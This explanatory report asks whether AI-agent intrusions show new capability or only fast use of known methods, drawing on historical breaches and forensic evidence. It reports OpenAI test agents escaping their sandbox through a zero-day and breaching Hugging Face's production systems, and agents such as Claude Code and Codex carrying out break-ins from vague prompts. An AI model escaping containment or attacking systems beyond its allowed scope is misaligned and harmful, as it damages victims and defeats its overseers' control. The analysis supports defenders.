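# Telling new AI capability from fast use of known attack methods after a security incident

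## What can be new about an attack

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools over many steps, choosing each step itself. When an agent breaks into a computer system, investigators have to judge whether it did something attackers could not do before or quickly applied well-known methods. Investigators have always had to judge how skilled an intruder was, but AI makes this harder because a machine can have speed without skill, or skill without speed, while the two used to come together in an experienced person.

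In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ross McKerchar, in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, a post for the security company Sophos, wrote that the techniques "were not novel". OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that its agents "identified novel security vulnerabilities". Both can be true, because McKerchar meant the general methods the agents used, which were to exploit a flaw, steal passwords and keys, and use those to get further in, while OpenAI meant specific flaws that the software's makers had not known about. The two accounts largely agree, since McKerchar also credits the agents with finding unknown flaws on their own, and OpenAI concedes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security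 intrusions".

### The stages of an intrusion

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides an attack into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. A burglary at a shared office building has the same stages. The burglar walks round the building and notes which windows look old (survey). He climbs the fire escape to one of them (delivery) and slips the latch with a bent wire (breach). Inside, he takes a ring of keys from reception and goes from office to office until he finds what he came for (affect).

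The weak latch is a vulnerability, which in computing means a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The bent wire and the knack of using it are the exploit, meaning the code or procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. If the latch's maker has already announced the weakness and is sending out replacements, it is a known vulnerability, and the burglar gets in only because the building's manager never fitted the new latch. If the maker doesn't know about the weakness, it is a zero-day, and no replacement exists. The keys are credentials, which in a computer system are passwords, keys and access tokens. Using them to go from one office to the next is lateral movement, which in computing means moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network. If the police later find the same scratches on a window across town, those scratches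 are like indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses and file fingerprints that others can use to recognise the same attacker.

The NCSC also separates commodity capability, meaning openly available tools and techniques that are fairly simple to use, from bespoke capability, which takes specialist knowledge to develop. A commodity technique, then, is a publicly documented attack method that needs only free tools or stolen passwords. The NCSC notes that bespoke tools usually become commodity ones after somebody catches them in use, sometimes within days. So an analyst has to judge whether a method was new on the day of the attack, because it may have become routine by the time of the final report.

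### Four different claims

People who call an AI-run attack new may mean any of four things, and they often slide from one to another.

The boldest claim about an attack is that its method is new. There is evidence from research, though not from a crime, that AI can help invent new methods. James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, built a system to invent attack techniques and described it in *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026). The system read 138 technical specifications, generated 30,000 candidate ideas and tried them on live websites that had authorised such testing. It confirmed roughly 700 vulnerable systems. Kettle also reports "a genuinely new class of vulnerability", but this came after he had put a human researcher back into the step where each finding suggests the next idea. Hughes (2026), in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?*, likewise credits the strongest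 results to Kettle's return at that step. Kettle had picked a field he had studied for four years so that he would notice if the system presented public knowledge as a discovery. Most investigators of a real break-in will not have such a specialist for every step.

A more modest claim is that the method is old but the flaw was unknown. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* (May 2026) announced the first attacker Google had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular system administration tool. Bypassing a login check is a very old kind of attack, but this particular flaw was new. OpenAI's sentence about novel vulnerabilities is also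 a claim of this kind. One of the ways into Hugging Face was template injection, a known method in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a program will process. PortSwigger lists template injection on servers among the techniques that trace back to Kettle's earlier research.

A separate claim is that an AI now does unaided what used to need an expert, even if every technique it uses is well known. This is a claim about autonomy, meaning how much of an operation the AI carried out without a person choosing the steps. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives this verdict on the July intrusion: "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." Hugging Face, the victim, initially took the same view. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the one important difference from earlier intrusions was that an AI agent system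 had driven this one from end to end. Evidence for autonomy is hard to get because a victim's records show what happened on its machines but seldom who decided on it. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and still had to learn from OpenAI which model was behind them. Provider logs, which are an AI company's own records of what its model was asked and what it did, can settle questions that the victim's records leave open.

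The last claim is that only the pace, scale or cost of an attack has changed. Hugging Face made this claim too, writing that such tools lower the cost of a long campaign and work at machine speed. McKerchar gives a clearer example, in which Sophos analysts found an attacker running a dozen AI agents to test ways of evading security software. The agents produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques, in days rather than the usual weeks. That account would hold even if all the techniques were already known.

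Autonomy and pace are easy to confuse because the same incident tends to show both, and the SANS piece ends by naming both as what is new. But an ordinary script can run very fast without choosing anything, and an agent that chooses every step can be slow. Claims about either one also depend on a comparison. Uplift is how much better an attacker does with AI than the same attacker would do without it. To measure it, an analyst needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI, given the people and tools otherwise available.

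More than one of the four can apply to a single intrusion, at different steps, and a single label for the whole intrusion will then be wrong about some of it. OpenAI's agents used a zero-day to leave their test environment. Once they had a foothold at Hugging Face, they followed what the company called "a standard escalation shape", in a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

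### What "sophisticated" means

The software developer Simon Willison gave a third verdict on the same intrusion in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), calling it "very sophisticated". That doesn't quite match any of the four claims, and the label has been unreliable in the past. Axios' *The myth of the sophisticated hacker* (2019) listed victims who had blamed "sophisticated" hackers within about a year, including a hamburger chain, a community college and a high school with 1,200 students. The label was accurate for only some of those hackers.

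Ben Buchanan's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (Belfer Center, 2017) tries to give "sophistication" a usable meaning. It starts with two cases from 2015. In the first, the security firm Kaspersky exposed a group it named Equation, probably a division of the US National Security Agency. The group had worked out how to hide malicious code in the built-in software of hard drives from 12 manufacturers, where it would survive even a disk wipe. In the second, the British telecoms company TalkTalk suffered several breaches and called one of them "sophisticated and coordinated". At least one of the intruders' methods was an old technique that basic precautions block, and the police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. Buchanan insists that an attack's success, as in the TalkTalk case, is not a measure of its sophistication.

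Buchanan also explains why the word spreads. A company that must disclose a breach would rather praise the intruder than admit its own lapses, and its insurance claim looks better if no reasonable defence could have stopped the attack. Security firms get attention for frightening reports. AI developers now have a motive that Buchanan could not have considered. The SANS Internet Storm Center warned that a disclosure like OpenAI's also serves as marketing for the model's abilities, and advised readers to discount it until someone independent backed it up. Willison pointed out that JFrog, which makes the software the agents had broken out through, listed eight separate vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in its release notes. This gives some support to the claim that the agents found real, previously unknown flaws, but it doesn't show how far they worked alone.

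For the grading itself, Buchanan looks at an operation from two sides. On the technical side he borrows six components from David Aitel, a former NSA operator:

- where the attackers get their tools
- how they use them
- how they communicate over the network
- how much they test beforehand
- how well their code survives attempts to remove it (persistence)
- how well they keep one operation from exposing another (operational security)

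Each component is a scale. For example, a program that disappears when the owner reinstalls the operating system is near the bottom of the persistence scale, and Equation's hard-drive code is near the top.

Buchanan judges the operational side of an attack by the intruders' speed, mistakes and scope. He reasons that fast intruders are probably experienced, because they have an efficient way in and waste little time once inside. Basic errors suggest inexperience. In the 2014 attack on the Sands casino company, the intruders wiped many computers but understood the network so poorly that they did less damage than they could have. Scope is how ambitious the mission is. For example, shutting down a power grid for a long time is much harder than locking one person out of a computer.

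Speed is a less reliable test of skill for AI agents than for people. Buchanan infers practice from speed, which is sound for people because they get fast by doing a thing many times, but an agent is fast whether or not it is any good. Mistakes are still informative. In the case Google reported, the criminals had a working zero-day, but errors in how they implemented it probably interfered with its use, according to SiliconANGLE. On Buchanan's scales, the tool rates high and the people using it rate low.

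### Ranking the attacker

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) ranks attackers rather than attacks, in six tiers based on their skill and resources. The report was written by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

| Tiers | What the attacker does with vulnerabilities | Difference within the pair | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
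| I and II | Uses known ones | Tier I relies on other people's code; Tier II can write its own tools | Malicious e-mail from an unknown sender (I) or from a supposed acquaintance (II) |
| III and IV | Discovers new ones | Tier IV has larger, well-organised teams | The Flame virus (IV) |
| V and VI | Creates them in well-protected systems | Tier V tampers with products before delivery; Tier VI adds spies and other state powers, and runs many operations at once | Soviet agents' doctored typewriters in US diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad |

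An agent that finds and exploits a zero-day has the skill of a Tier III attacker. But the tiers bundle skill with money and staff, because in 2013 nobody could have the skill without the other two. The task force observed that low-tier attackers can use very sophisticated tools once somebody else has developed and exposed them. With a capable agent, they no longer have to wait for that. Someone with Tier I knowledge could in principle direct the agent at software with a flaw nobody has found yet, and no tier describes that person.

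### Skilled attackers with simple tools

Both schemes have to account for capable attackers who choose simple methods. Buchanan calls this the conservation of sophistication, meaning that attackers have an incentive to use the least sophisticated capability that will do the job. Public tools cost them nothing to develop, and because everyone has these tools, it is harder to tell who was responsible. Using them also keeps an attacker's best tools out of investigators' hands. Researchers believe Equation used its hard-drive code just five times. The Defense Science Board similarly says that attackers in its upper tiers work at the lowest level that will succeed and hide among the many less capable attackers.

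The two schemes place this attacker differently. Under Buchanan's, the operation rates low but the attacker's sophistication remains an open question, and he warns analysts never to infer a lack of sophistication from the use of public tools. In the Defense Science Board's tiers, an attacker keeps its rank whatever tools it uses, which is logical but not much help to an investigator who has only one operation to examine. Under either scheme, an operation shows only the minimum skill an intruder has.

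That holds for AI agents too, although the reasons may differ. An agent that logs in with a password it found on the internet may have tried an easy method first and succeeded. It is probably not saving its best exploits for a harder target. The investigator still learns little about what the agent would have done if the password had failed.

### What depends on the answer

What is new about an attack most immediately affects how to spend money on defence. McKerchar argues that long-established disciplines hold up well against AI intruders. For instance, controls that block whole classes of exploit technique work against zero-days as well as known vulnerabilities. If he is right, unknown flaws weaken the case for relying on patches, because no patch exists yet, but they do not require a new kind of product. A new attack method might, because it could get past controls built around the old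 ones. If the pace has changed, the money should go to response. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The Defense Science Board says that good defences can stop Tiers I and II, that fixing known vulnerabilities is not enough against Tiers III and IV, and that a country also needs deterrence against Tiers V and VI.

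AI developers also have to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and OpenAI runs tests like the one that went wrong in July to help it decide. Whether a model has crossed a developer's danger threshold can depend on whether it found a flaw by itself or reused someone's password.

Some of the questions lawmakers hear do not depend on whether an attack was new. Schneier asked why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that question would still apply if every step had been decades old. Requests for new powers or spending, however, usually rest on a claim about what attackers can now do. OpenAI described the arrival of attacking agent groups as a "dramatic shift" in capability, while the SANS Internet Storm Center told its readers that AI was changing the economics of attacks and not their physics. Buchanan worried that exaggeration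 makes defence look futile. Understatement can mislead just as easily, because a legislator who hears only that the techniques were old may not realise that carrying them out no longer requires an expert.

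## What basic tools and ordinary automation had already done

Before crediting an AI agent with a new ability, an analyst needs to know what attackers had already done without one. Teenagers have broken into military networks and some of the best-defended companies in the world, and a 376-byte program once disrupted flights and cash machines within minutes. Official inquiries and technical papers describe many of these cases in enough detail to serve as a baseline.

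### Attackers who turned out to be teenagers

In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified computers at American military bases. The United States was then sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had closed certain sites to UN weapons inspectors. Investigators traced part of the intruders' route through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq. The intruders were two 16-year-olds in California, guided by an older teenager in Israel.

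The case became known as Solar Sunrise, and the National Security Archive (2023), which publishes declassified government documents, has collected its records. The teenagers used a flaw in the Solaris operating system, which many bases ran. The IT Law Wiki calls the flaw well known and describes a simple routine in which the intruders probed for the flaw, broke in, planted a program to gather data, and returned later to collect the data. By 25 February the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised military systems. None held classified material, but the CIA director, George Tenet, told the Senate that they included logistics and administrative systems the military needs to deploy its forces.

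Hamre called the intrusions the "most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had seen. That may have been a fair description of the pattern, but it doesn't take much organisation for someone to look systematic by trying one working exploit on every base. Officials suspected Iraq because of the timing and the route, neither of which is evidence about technique. They were also less fooled than the story usually suggests. According to *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), a report from the Pentagon's press service, Hamre said that after about a week they were convinced it was "probably hackers". The overseas link kept them from being sure, so they continued working 24-hour shifts.

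The attacker who breached TalkTalk in 2015 used SQL injection, which means entering database instructions where a website expects ordinary text. TalkTalk called the breach sophisticated, but web developers had known about this kind of flaw, and how to prevent it, for well over a decade. Britain's Information Commissioner found that the attacker reached the data of nearly 157,000 customers. A 17-year-old later admitted hacking offences connected with the breach.

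The Lapsus$ attacks are harder to blame on one careless victim, because the group attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies between late 2021 and late 2022. It stole source code and demanded payments, but rarely followed up on the demands. The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, counted eight to ten known members as of April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil, some of them juveniles. The Board received no evidence of a link to any state and found that the group did not use novel zero-days.

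Lapsus$ and similar groups generally built no tools of their own. Most of what they used was for sale or already on the victim's machines. They bought stolen passwords, tricked employees into helping, and took over employees' phone numbers to receive login codes sent by text message. An analyst who saw only the list of victims would probably have assumed a much more capable attacker. Lapsus$ was soon identified because it announced its attacks on a public Telegram channel and polled its followers on whom to target next.

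These attackers did have some skill, though. The Board credited Lapsus$ with "flashes of creativity", and researchers told the Board that attackers of this kind often mixed simple methods with advanced technical knowledge. Some attacks depended on knowing how the target's business and engineering teams worked. The Board could not always separate Lapsus$ from related groups, so its findings about tools describe a class of attackers rather than Lapsus$ alone.

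The Board also noted that the attacks were fast and that some of the activity appeared automated. The attacks took place in 2021 and 2022, before AI agents could have run such a campaign. An investigator who sees the same pace today might easily attribute it to AI.

### Equifax and the two-month-old fix

The 2017 breach of Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, did far more damage than any of these, and it also began with a known vulnerability. Equifax holds financial records on most American adults. The flaw was in Apache Struts, a free software package for building web applications. The foundation that oversees Struts issued a fix in March 2017. The thieves began taking data two months later, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018).

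*Data Protection* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, gives more exact dates. On 8 March a government team published a notice about the flaw. On 10 March unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for it, found it on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports, and got in using software written for the purpose. They confirmed that they could run commands but took nothing at that point. The theft began on 13 May, and Equifax noticed it on 29 July.

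In March 2017, somebody tried a newly published flaw on Equifax's servers within two days. This is a useful baseline for speed, because an AI agent that does the same to a company within 48 hours has not done anything new.

Equifax's disputes website connected to three databases. While searching them, the attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords that gave them access to 48 more. They ran about 9,000 queries and took personal information on at least 145.5 million people. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts the final count at 148 million, or 56% of American adults.

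At nearly every stage a routine precaution had failed. Equifax had circulated the government's notice, but its mailing list was out of date, so the people who should have installed the fix never received the notice. A scan a week later missed the vulnerable server. A device that should have inspected traffic leaving the network could not read encrypted data because Equifax had let a digital certificate expire. GAO reports that it expired about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee says it went unrenewed for 19 months. The committee's staff judged the breach "entirely preventable". The number of victims reflects how much data Equifax held and how poorly it had divided that data up, so it is very weak evidence about the thieves.

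### Machine speed before AI agents

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone directing it. The Morris worm of 1988, a Cornell graduate student's experiment that went wrong, was the first to cause national alarm. It infected about 10% of the machines on the internet, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. The worm guessed weak passwords and used known weaknesses, but it also got in through a buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has set aside room for and the excess overwrites other parts of its memory. Few attackers had used that technique at the time, so the worm was partly new in method as well as fast.

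People have compared the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face with the Morris worm, but their comparisons concern liability and effects rather than technique, so they don't help an analyst decide whether OpenAI's agents did anything new. Schneier brought up the worm to ask about legal liability, since it "was also an experiment that escaped the lab". Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, called the 2026 intrusion the "most consequential hack" since Morris.

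By January 2003 buffer overflows were routine, and the Slammer worm used one to spread faster than any worm before it. Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues (2003), in *Slammer Worm Dissection*, reconstructed what happened from traffic logs. Slammer attacked a Microsoft database program, infecting at least 75,000 machines and reaching more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It carried no instructions to do harm, but its traffic overloaded networks, and the results included cancelled flights, cash machine failures and trouble at an emergency call centre near Seattle. A researcher had discovered the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had issued a fix before the flaw became public, so owners had had about six months to install it.

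In the first minute, the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to an earlier report on the website of CAIDA, an internet measurement centre. At that rate, going from one machine to 75,000, a little over 16 doublings, would take about two minutes and 20 seconds. Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled every 37 minutes and would have needed about ten hours to infect as many. In practice, Slammer slowed down after a few minutes because its copies were competing for the available bandwidth.

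The difference between the two worms came mostly from how they sent copies of themselves. Code Red had to open a connection to each address it tried and wait for an answer. Slammer fitted into a single packet that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. The vulnerability it exploited happened to permit this. Slammer's author, who has never been identified, borrowed much of the code from a published exploit and made mistakes in the part that picked random addresses, which put large parts of the internet out of each copy's reach. Moore and colleagues rated the author's programming skill as "decent, but not remarkable".

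"Inside the Slammer Worm" describes speed as the worm's most novel feature and rightly treats it as important. Many network administrators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick for people but far too late to protect the vulnerable machines. Greater speed alone can defeat defences that depend on people responding, but it isn't evidence that the attacker was clever.

The Mirai botnet of 2016 used an even simpler method. A botnet is a collection of hijacked devices that one operator controls, and Mirai's were mostly home routers, cameras and similar equipment. It got into them by trying 64 well-known factory-set combinations of username and password, which worked on devices whose owners had never changed them. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reports nearly 65,000 infections in the first 20 hours, or roughly one a second, and a peak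 of 600,000 at the end of November. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* gives the same peak size but dates it to September.

Mirai's operators used the botnet to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed. One target, the French hosting company OVH, reported attacks of more than a terabit per second, the largest on public record at the time. The botnet also knocked out Dyn, which many large websites relied on to direct their visitors. Three young Americans later pleaded guilty to creating Mirai. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) concluded that "novice malicious techniques" can threaten even some of the best-defended targets if they capture enough cheap devices.

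### How breaches usually begin

Famous cases show what simple methods can do, but not how often attackers rely on them. Two annual counts help with that, one from the American telecoms company Verizon, which pools data from many contributors, and one from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates breaches for clients.

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. For the first time in the report's 19 years, attackers got in more often by exploiting vulnerabilities than by using stolen credentials (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Of the breaches, 31% began with a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*), and 13% began with stolen credentials (Underhill, *2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

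Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the firm's investigations during 2025 and has similar figures, with 32% for exploits and 9% for stolen credentials (down from 16% in 2024). Exploits have led Mandiant's list for six years, so they led before there were capable AI agents. But SecurityWeek reports from the same study that the order changes completely when the victim's systems are in the cloud.

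| How the intruder got in | All Mandiant cases, 2025 | Cloud cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a vulnerability | 32% | 6% |
| Tricked someone by phone (voice phishing) | 11% | 23% |
| Used stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Tricked someone by e-mail | 6% | 15% |
| Had help from an insider | 6% | 14% |
| Came through a supplier or other third party | 5% | 17% |

Exploits are the most common way into a company's own servers but a fairly rare way into cloud accounts, so an analyst judging whether an AI agent's way in was unusual should compare it with intrusions into the same kind of system.

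These figures cover only the first step of each intrusion. The Equifax breach would count as an exploit, although stored passwords gave the attackers access to 48 of the 51 databases. The categories also understate how much passwords matter, because Mandiant counts a case as voice phishing when a caller talks an employee into giving up a password.

Mandiant's exploit category covers any catalogued software flaw, whether or not a fix existed at the time of the attack, and Verizon's 31% covers vulnerabilities in general, so neither firm's headline figure shows how common zero-days are. Mandiant reports that the three flaws it saw exploited most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days at first. But much of the exploitation came after a fix was available. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before its fix came out in April 2025, and Google's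 analysts tracked six more afterwards. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft SharePoint flaw before the fix, and three did so after.

The Oracle case matters most for judging AI incidents. Google's analysts suspect the criminal group FIN11, which appears to have exploited the flaw in August 2025, before a fix was available, and then sent extortion e-mails to the victims. Mandiant describes this sequence as a hallmark of the group's past work. Criminal gangs' use of zero-days was therefore already part of the baseline by 2025. A zero-day alone doesn't make an AI-run attack exceptional, and it is more useful to ask who or what found the flaw.

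Verizon's researchers blame the jump in its figures from 20% to 31% more on organisations falling behind with fixes than on AI assistance, though they expect new models to make matters worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) also stresses that companies were getting worse at installing fixes. Mandiant saw attackers using AI more and more in 2025, especially early in an attack, but did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. It traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

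Both counts end before the AI incidents of 2026, so they are a suitable baseline but cannot show what AI has changed since then.

### Why damage and speed are poor evidence of skill

An observation is evidence of skill only if skilled attackers produce it more often than unskilled ones. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the attacker is skilled divided by its probability if the attacker is not. A ratio near 1 means the observation is weak evidence either way.

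The size of the damage is weaker evidence of new AI capability than people expect, because it depends heavily on how much data sits behind one weak point or how many machines share the same flaw. A famous victim is not much better evidence, because large companies have thousands of employees, along with suppliers and phone carriers, and an attacker needs only one of them to make a mistake. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the organisations that held out best against Lapsus$ and similar groups were those with several layers of defence.

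Speed is even weaker evidence of new AI capability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July took about 17,600 recorded actions in four and a half days, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier quotes. That is fewer than three a minute, whereas a single machine infected with the Slammer worm sent more than 17,600 probes in five seconds. The rate of activity in the July intrusion was therefore not new. A fast handoff of access doesn't show that a machine was in charge either, since Mandiant found that one criminal group sometimes passes its access to another in under 30 seconds.

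Damage is evidence of an attacker's ability when the attacker could only have caused it by understanding how the victim's systems or staff worked. The Lapsus$ attacks that depended on a target's engineering workflows are therefore better evidence of ability than the number of victims.

Cases like these show that it is unsafe to infer an attacker's skill from the damage done, but they don't show how often that inference is wrong, because surprising cases are more likely to be remembered. People remember Solar Sunrise because the culprits were teenagers, while suspected state attacks that turn out to be state attacks get less attention. An analyst should stop treating damage and speed as evidence of skill, but should not conclude that the attacker was probably an amateur.

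In 2020 the United States charged four members of a Chinese military research institute with the Equifax theft (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*). No court has tested the charges. If they are true, a state that could presumably have used a much harder method got in through a published flaw, as Buchanan's conservation of sophistication would predict. GAO had noted in 2018 that attackers usually save custom tools for targets whose defences justify them.

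The signs of a more careful operator came after the break-in. According to the indictment, the intruders routed their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries, hid their commands inside encrypted channels that Equifax already used, and wiped log files every day. The entry itself would not have distinguished them from less careful intruders. Two months earlier, in what GAO treats as a separate incident, someone had entered the same website through the same flaw, looked around and left. Investigators still don't know who it was.

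## Establishing what the AI did and what people did

After a break-in, investigators have to establish whether an AI model took part and, if so, how much it decided. For example, a comment in the attack code may show that a model wrote it, but a person may still have picked the target, run the code and chosen what to steal.

Investigators were tracing attacks to whoever was responsible, which they call attribution, long before AI agents existed. In "Attributing Cyber Attacks" (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan divide this work into three layers. The technical layer covers how the intruders got in and what they ran. The operational layer covers what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have carried it out. The strategic layer covers who was responsible and why. They treat attribution as a matter of degree and doubt that any purely technical routine can settle it.

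Whether a model wrote the commands is a technical question, how much it decided is an operational question, and who wanted the attack is a strategic question. Confidence in one answer doesn't justify confidence in the others. For example, investigators might know exactly which model wrote the commands but not who set it running.

### What each kind of trace can show

The table ranks five kinds of evidence, starting with the one that reveals most about how a person and a model divided the work.

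| Evidence | What it can establish | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | What somebody asked the model to do, and what it did in response | Someone other than the account holder sent the requests |
| Prompts and session records on an attacker's server | The same, for the agents on that machine | The sessions belong to another user, or the attacker used AI only for other work |
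| Malware that calls a model | The author built a model into the attack | The program is a research prototype, or never ran |
| Style of code and comments | A model probably wrote the code | A person had an assistant write it beforehand |
| Timing and pattern of actions | Nobody typed the commands by hand | An ordinary script or scanner did the work |

Provider logs are the first source to check because they record what people asked the AI to do. In a threat report on one extortion operation, Anthropic describes its Claude Code agent scanning thousands of the gateways that let staff connect from home. The report also includes a session summary whose main request was to breach company systems "using supplied access details". A victim would have seen the logins but not the request, so it could not have known that the agent was given those details rather than finding them itself.

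These logs have gaps too. A provider logs only the use of its own models, so it misses anything the attacker did with a competitor's model or with one running on the attacker's own hardware. The logs also contain the agent's reports of its success, which may be wrong. The account may also belong to another victim, in which case the provider's records lead to that victim instead of the attacker. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, based on a worldwide network of decoy AI servers, found attackers taking over other people's exposed AI services and using them, without the owners' knowledge, to run attacking agents against third parties.

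Session records on a server can be as detailed as provider logs, but investigators get them only when an attacker is careless. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of such records. In one case, a Turkish-speaking operator had hijacked file-sharing programs on other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 machines connected at once. The operator used AI extensively on their own servers to repair logins and edit code, but the recovered conversations did not connect it to making or running the mining tools. An investigator who found the agent and the mining tools side by side could easily have assumed that the agent had made the tools. The same operator had also discussed running several AI workers in parallel and giving them orders by phone app. Talos found no evidence that this system ever worked, so the prompts are evidence only of a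 plan.

Malware that calls a model contains the request it will send, which is good evidence of what its author intended but weaker evidence of whether or how it was used in an attack. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype in which a language model carries out every stage of a ransomware attack without a human operator. The security company ESET found a copy in August 2025 and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, before researchers at New York University identified it as theirs. Even when such a program has been used in a crime, the model writes new instructions each time the program runs, so unless someone captured them, investigators have only the request and not the model's response.

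### The hacker who breached 14 companies

The fullest public record of a criminal working with an agent comes from OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026. A hacker had broken into a server that belonged to a friend of the OALABS researchers and was using it to attack others. The friend copied the hacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. The directory contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, mostly with Claude Code and the rest with OpenAI's Codex, including the hacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. Other files documented the breach of at least 14 companies.

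The prompts were short and vague. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) gives "recon this" as a typical example, and Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, adds that they were full of typos. Given such prompts, Claude researched the services a company had exposed, identified possible vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, confirmed that it had access and collected data. It then wrote a report on each successful break-in, estimating how many dollars the data might earn. OALABS notes that both models were at least a generation old by then.

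The models' safeguards flagged only ten policy violations in all those sessions, mostly when the hacker asked how to make money from what he had taken. The logs don't show that he made any money from it.

He made basic mistakes. He kept the agents on a machine he didn't control, so its owner could read everything. He asked Claude to improve his résumé, which contained his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether somebody had hacked one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

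These logs mix the hacker's sessions with a software developer's, because the hacker copied Claude, with its history, from the developer's machine, which he compromised on 2 February 2026. OALABS had to put everything in chronological order to separate the two. A developer might also ask for help with a résumé, so the résumé identifies the hacker only if that session was his. The home address and other evidence supported the researchers' reading, but a less careful investigator might have named the developer as the hacker.

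Vague prompts are also weaker evidence of inexperience than they seem, and what a person notices and corrects is better evidence of skill. Cisco Talos recovered sessions from the operator of a bulk e-mail system who gave instructions such as "u do it" and left nearly all the programming to AI. Talos still rated this person an intermediate-to-advanced mail operator, because the prompts showed an understanding of how e-mail companies judge and limit senders, and because the operator noticed when the AI's figures were implausible. Another person in the collection, who was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, asked questions that showed little understanding of how the software worked.

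By that test the OALABS hacker still looks inexperienced, since the researchers found that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical execution he seemed to lack. His carelessness about his identity also suggests inexperience, but less strongly, because Lapsus$ announced its attacks in public and still had skilled members.

The logs show fairly exactly what the hacker and the agent each did. The hacker seems to have supplied the targets and the aim, and the agent supplied most of the method. Measured by number of actions, the agent did nearly all the work, because one short prompt can set off dozens of actions. But the hacker chose to attack a company and to look for a buyer. Any estimate of an AI's share of an attack, such as the 80–90% reported for the GTG-1002 espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, therefore depends on what is counted.

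An agent's autonomy can also change during an operation. A Spanish-speaking attacker in the Talos collection guided an agent through its first tests of some phone apps, then switched it to an autonomous mode, where it worked through a list of targets and wrote up what it found.

These collections include only attackers who carelessly left logs behind. Attackers who delete their records, or who never keep them on a stolen server, are missing and are probably more skilled on average. Recovered prompts are therefore a poor sample of people who attack with AI, though they are excellent evidence about the person who wrote them.

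### Telling an agent from a script

Investigators usually have no prompts to examine, only evidence of what happened on the victim's machines. Michael Clark, who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, has published two detailed attempts to recognise an AI agent from this kind of evidence.

Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, examined an intrusion of 10 May 2026. The attacker got in through a known vulnerability in a programming tool, took cloud credentials from the tool, and used them to reach an internal database. The last stage took 113 seconds and consisted of eight sessions from six internet addresses. To identify an AI agent, Clark asks whether the commands were written beforehand or composed during the attack, and doesn't treat the speed or the number of addresses as evidence of one.

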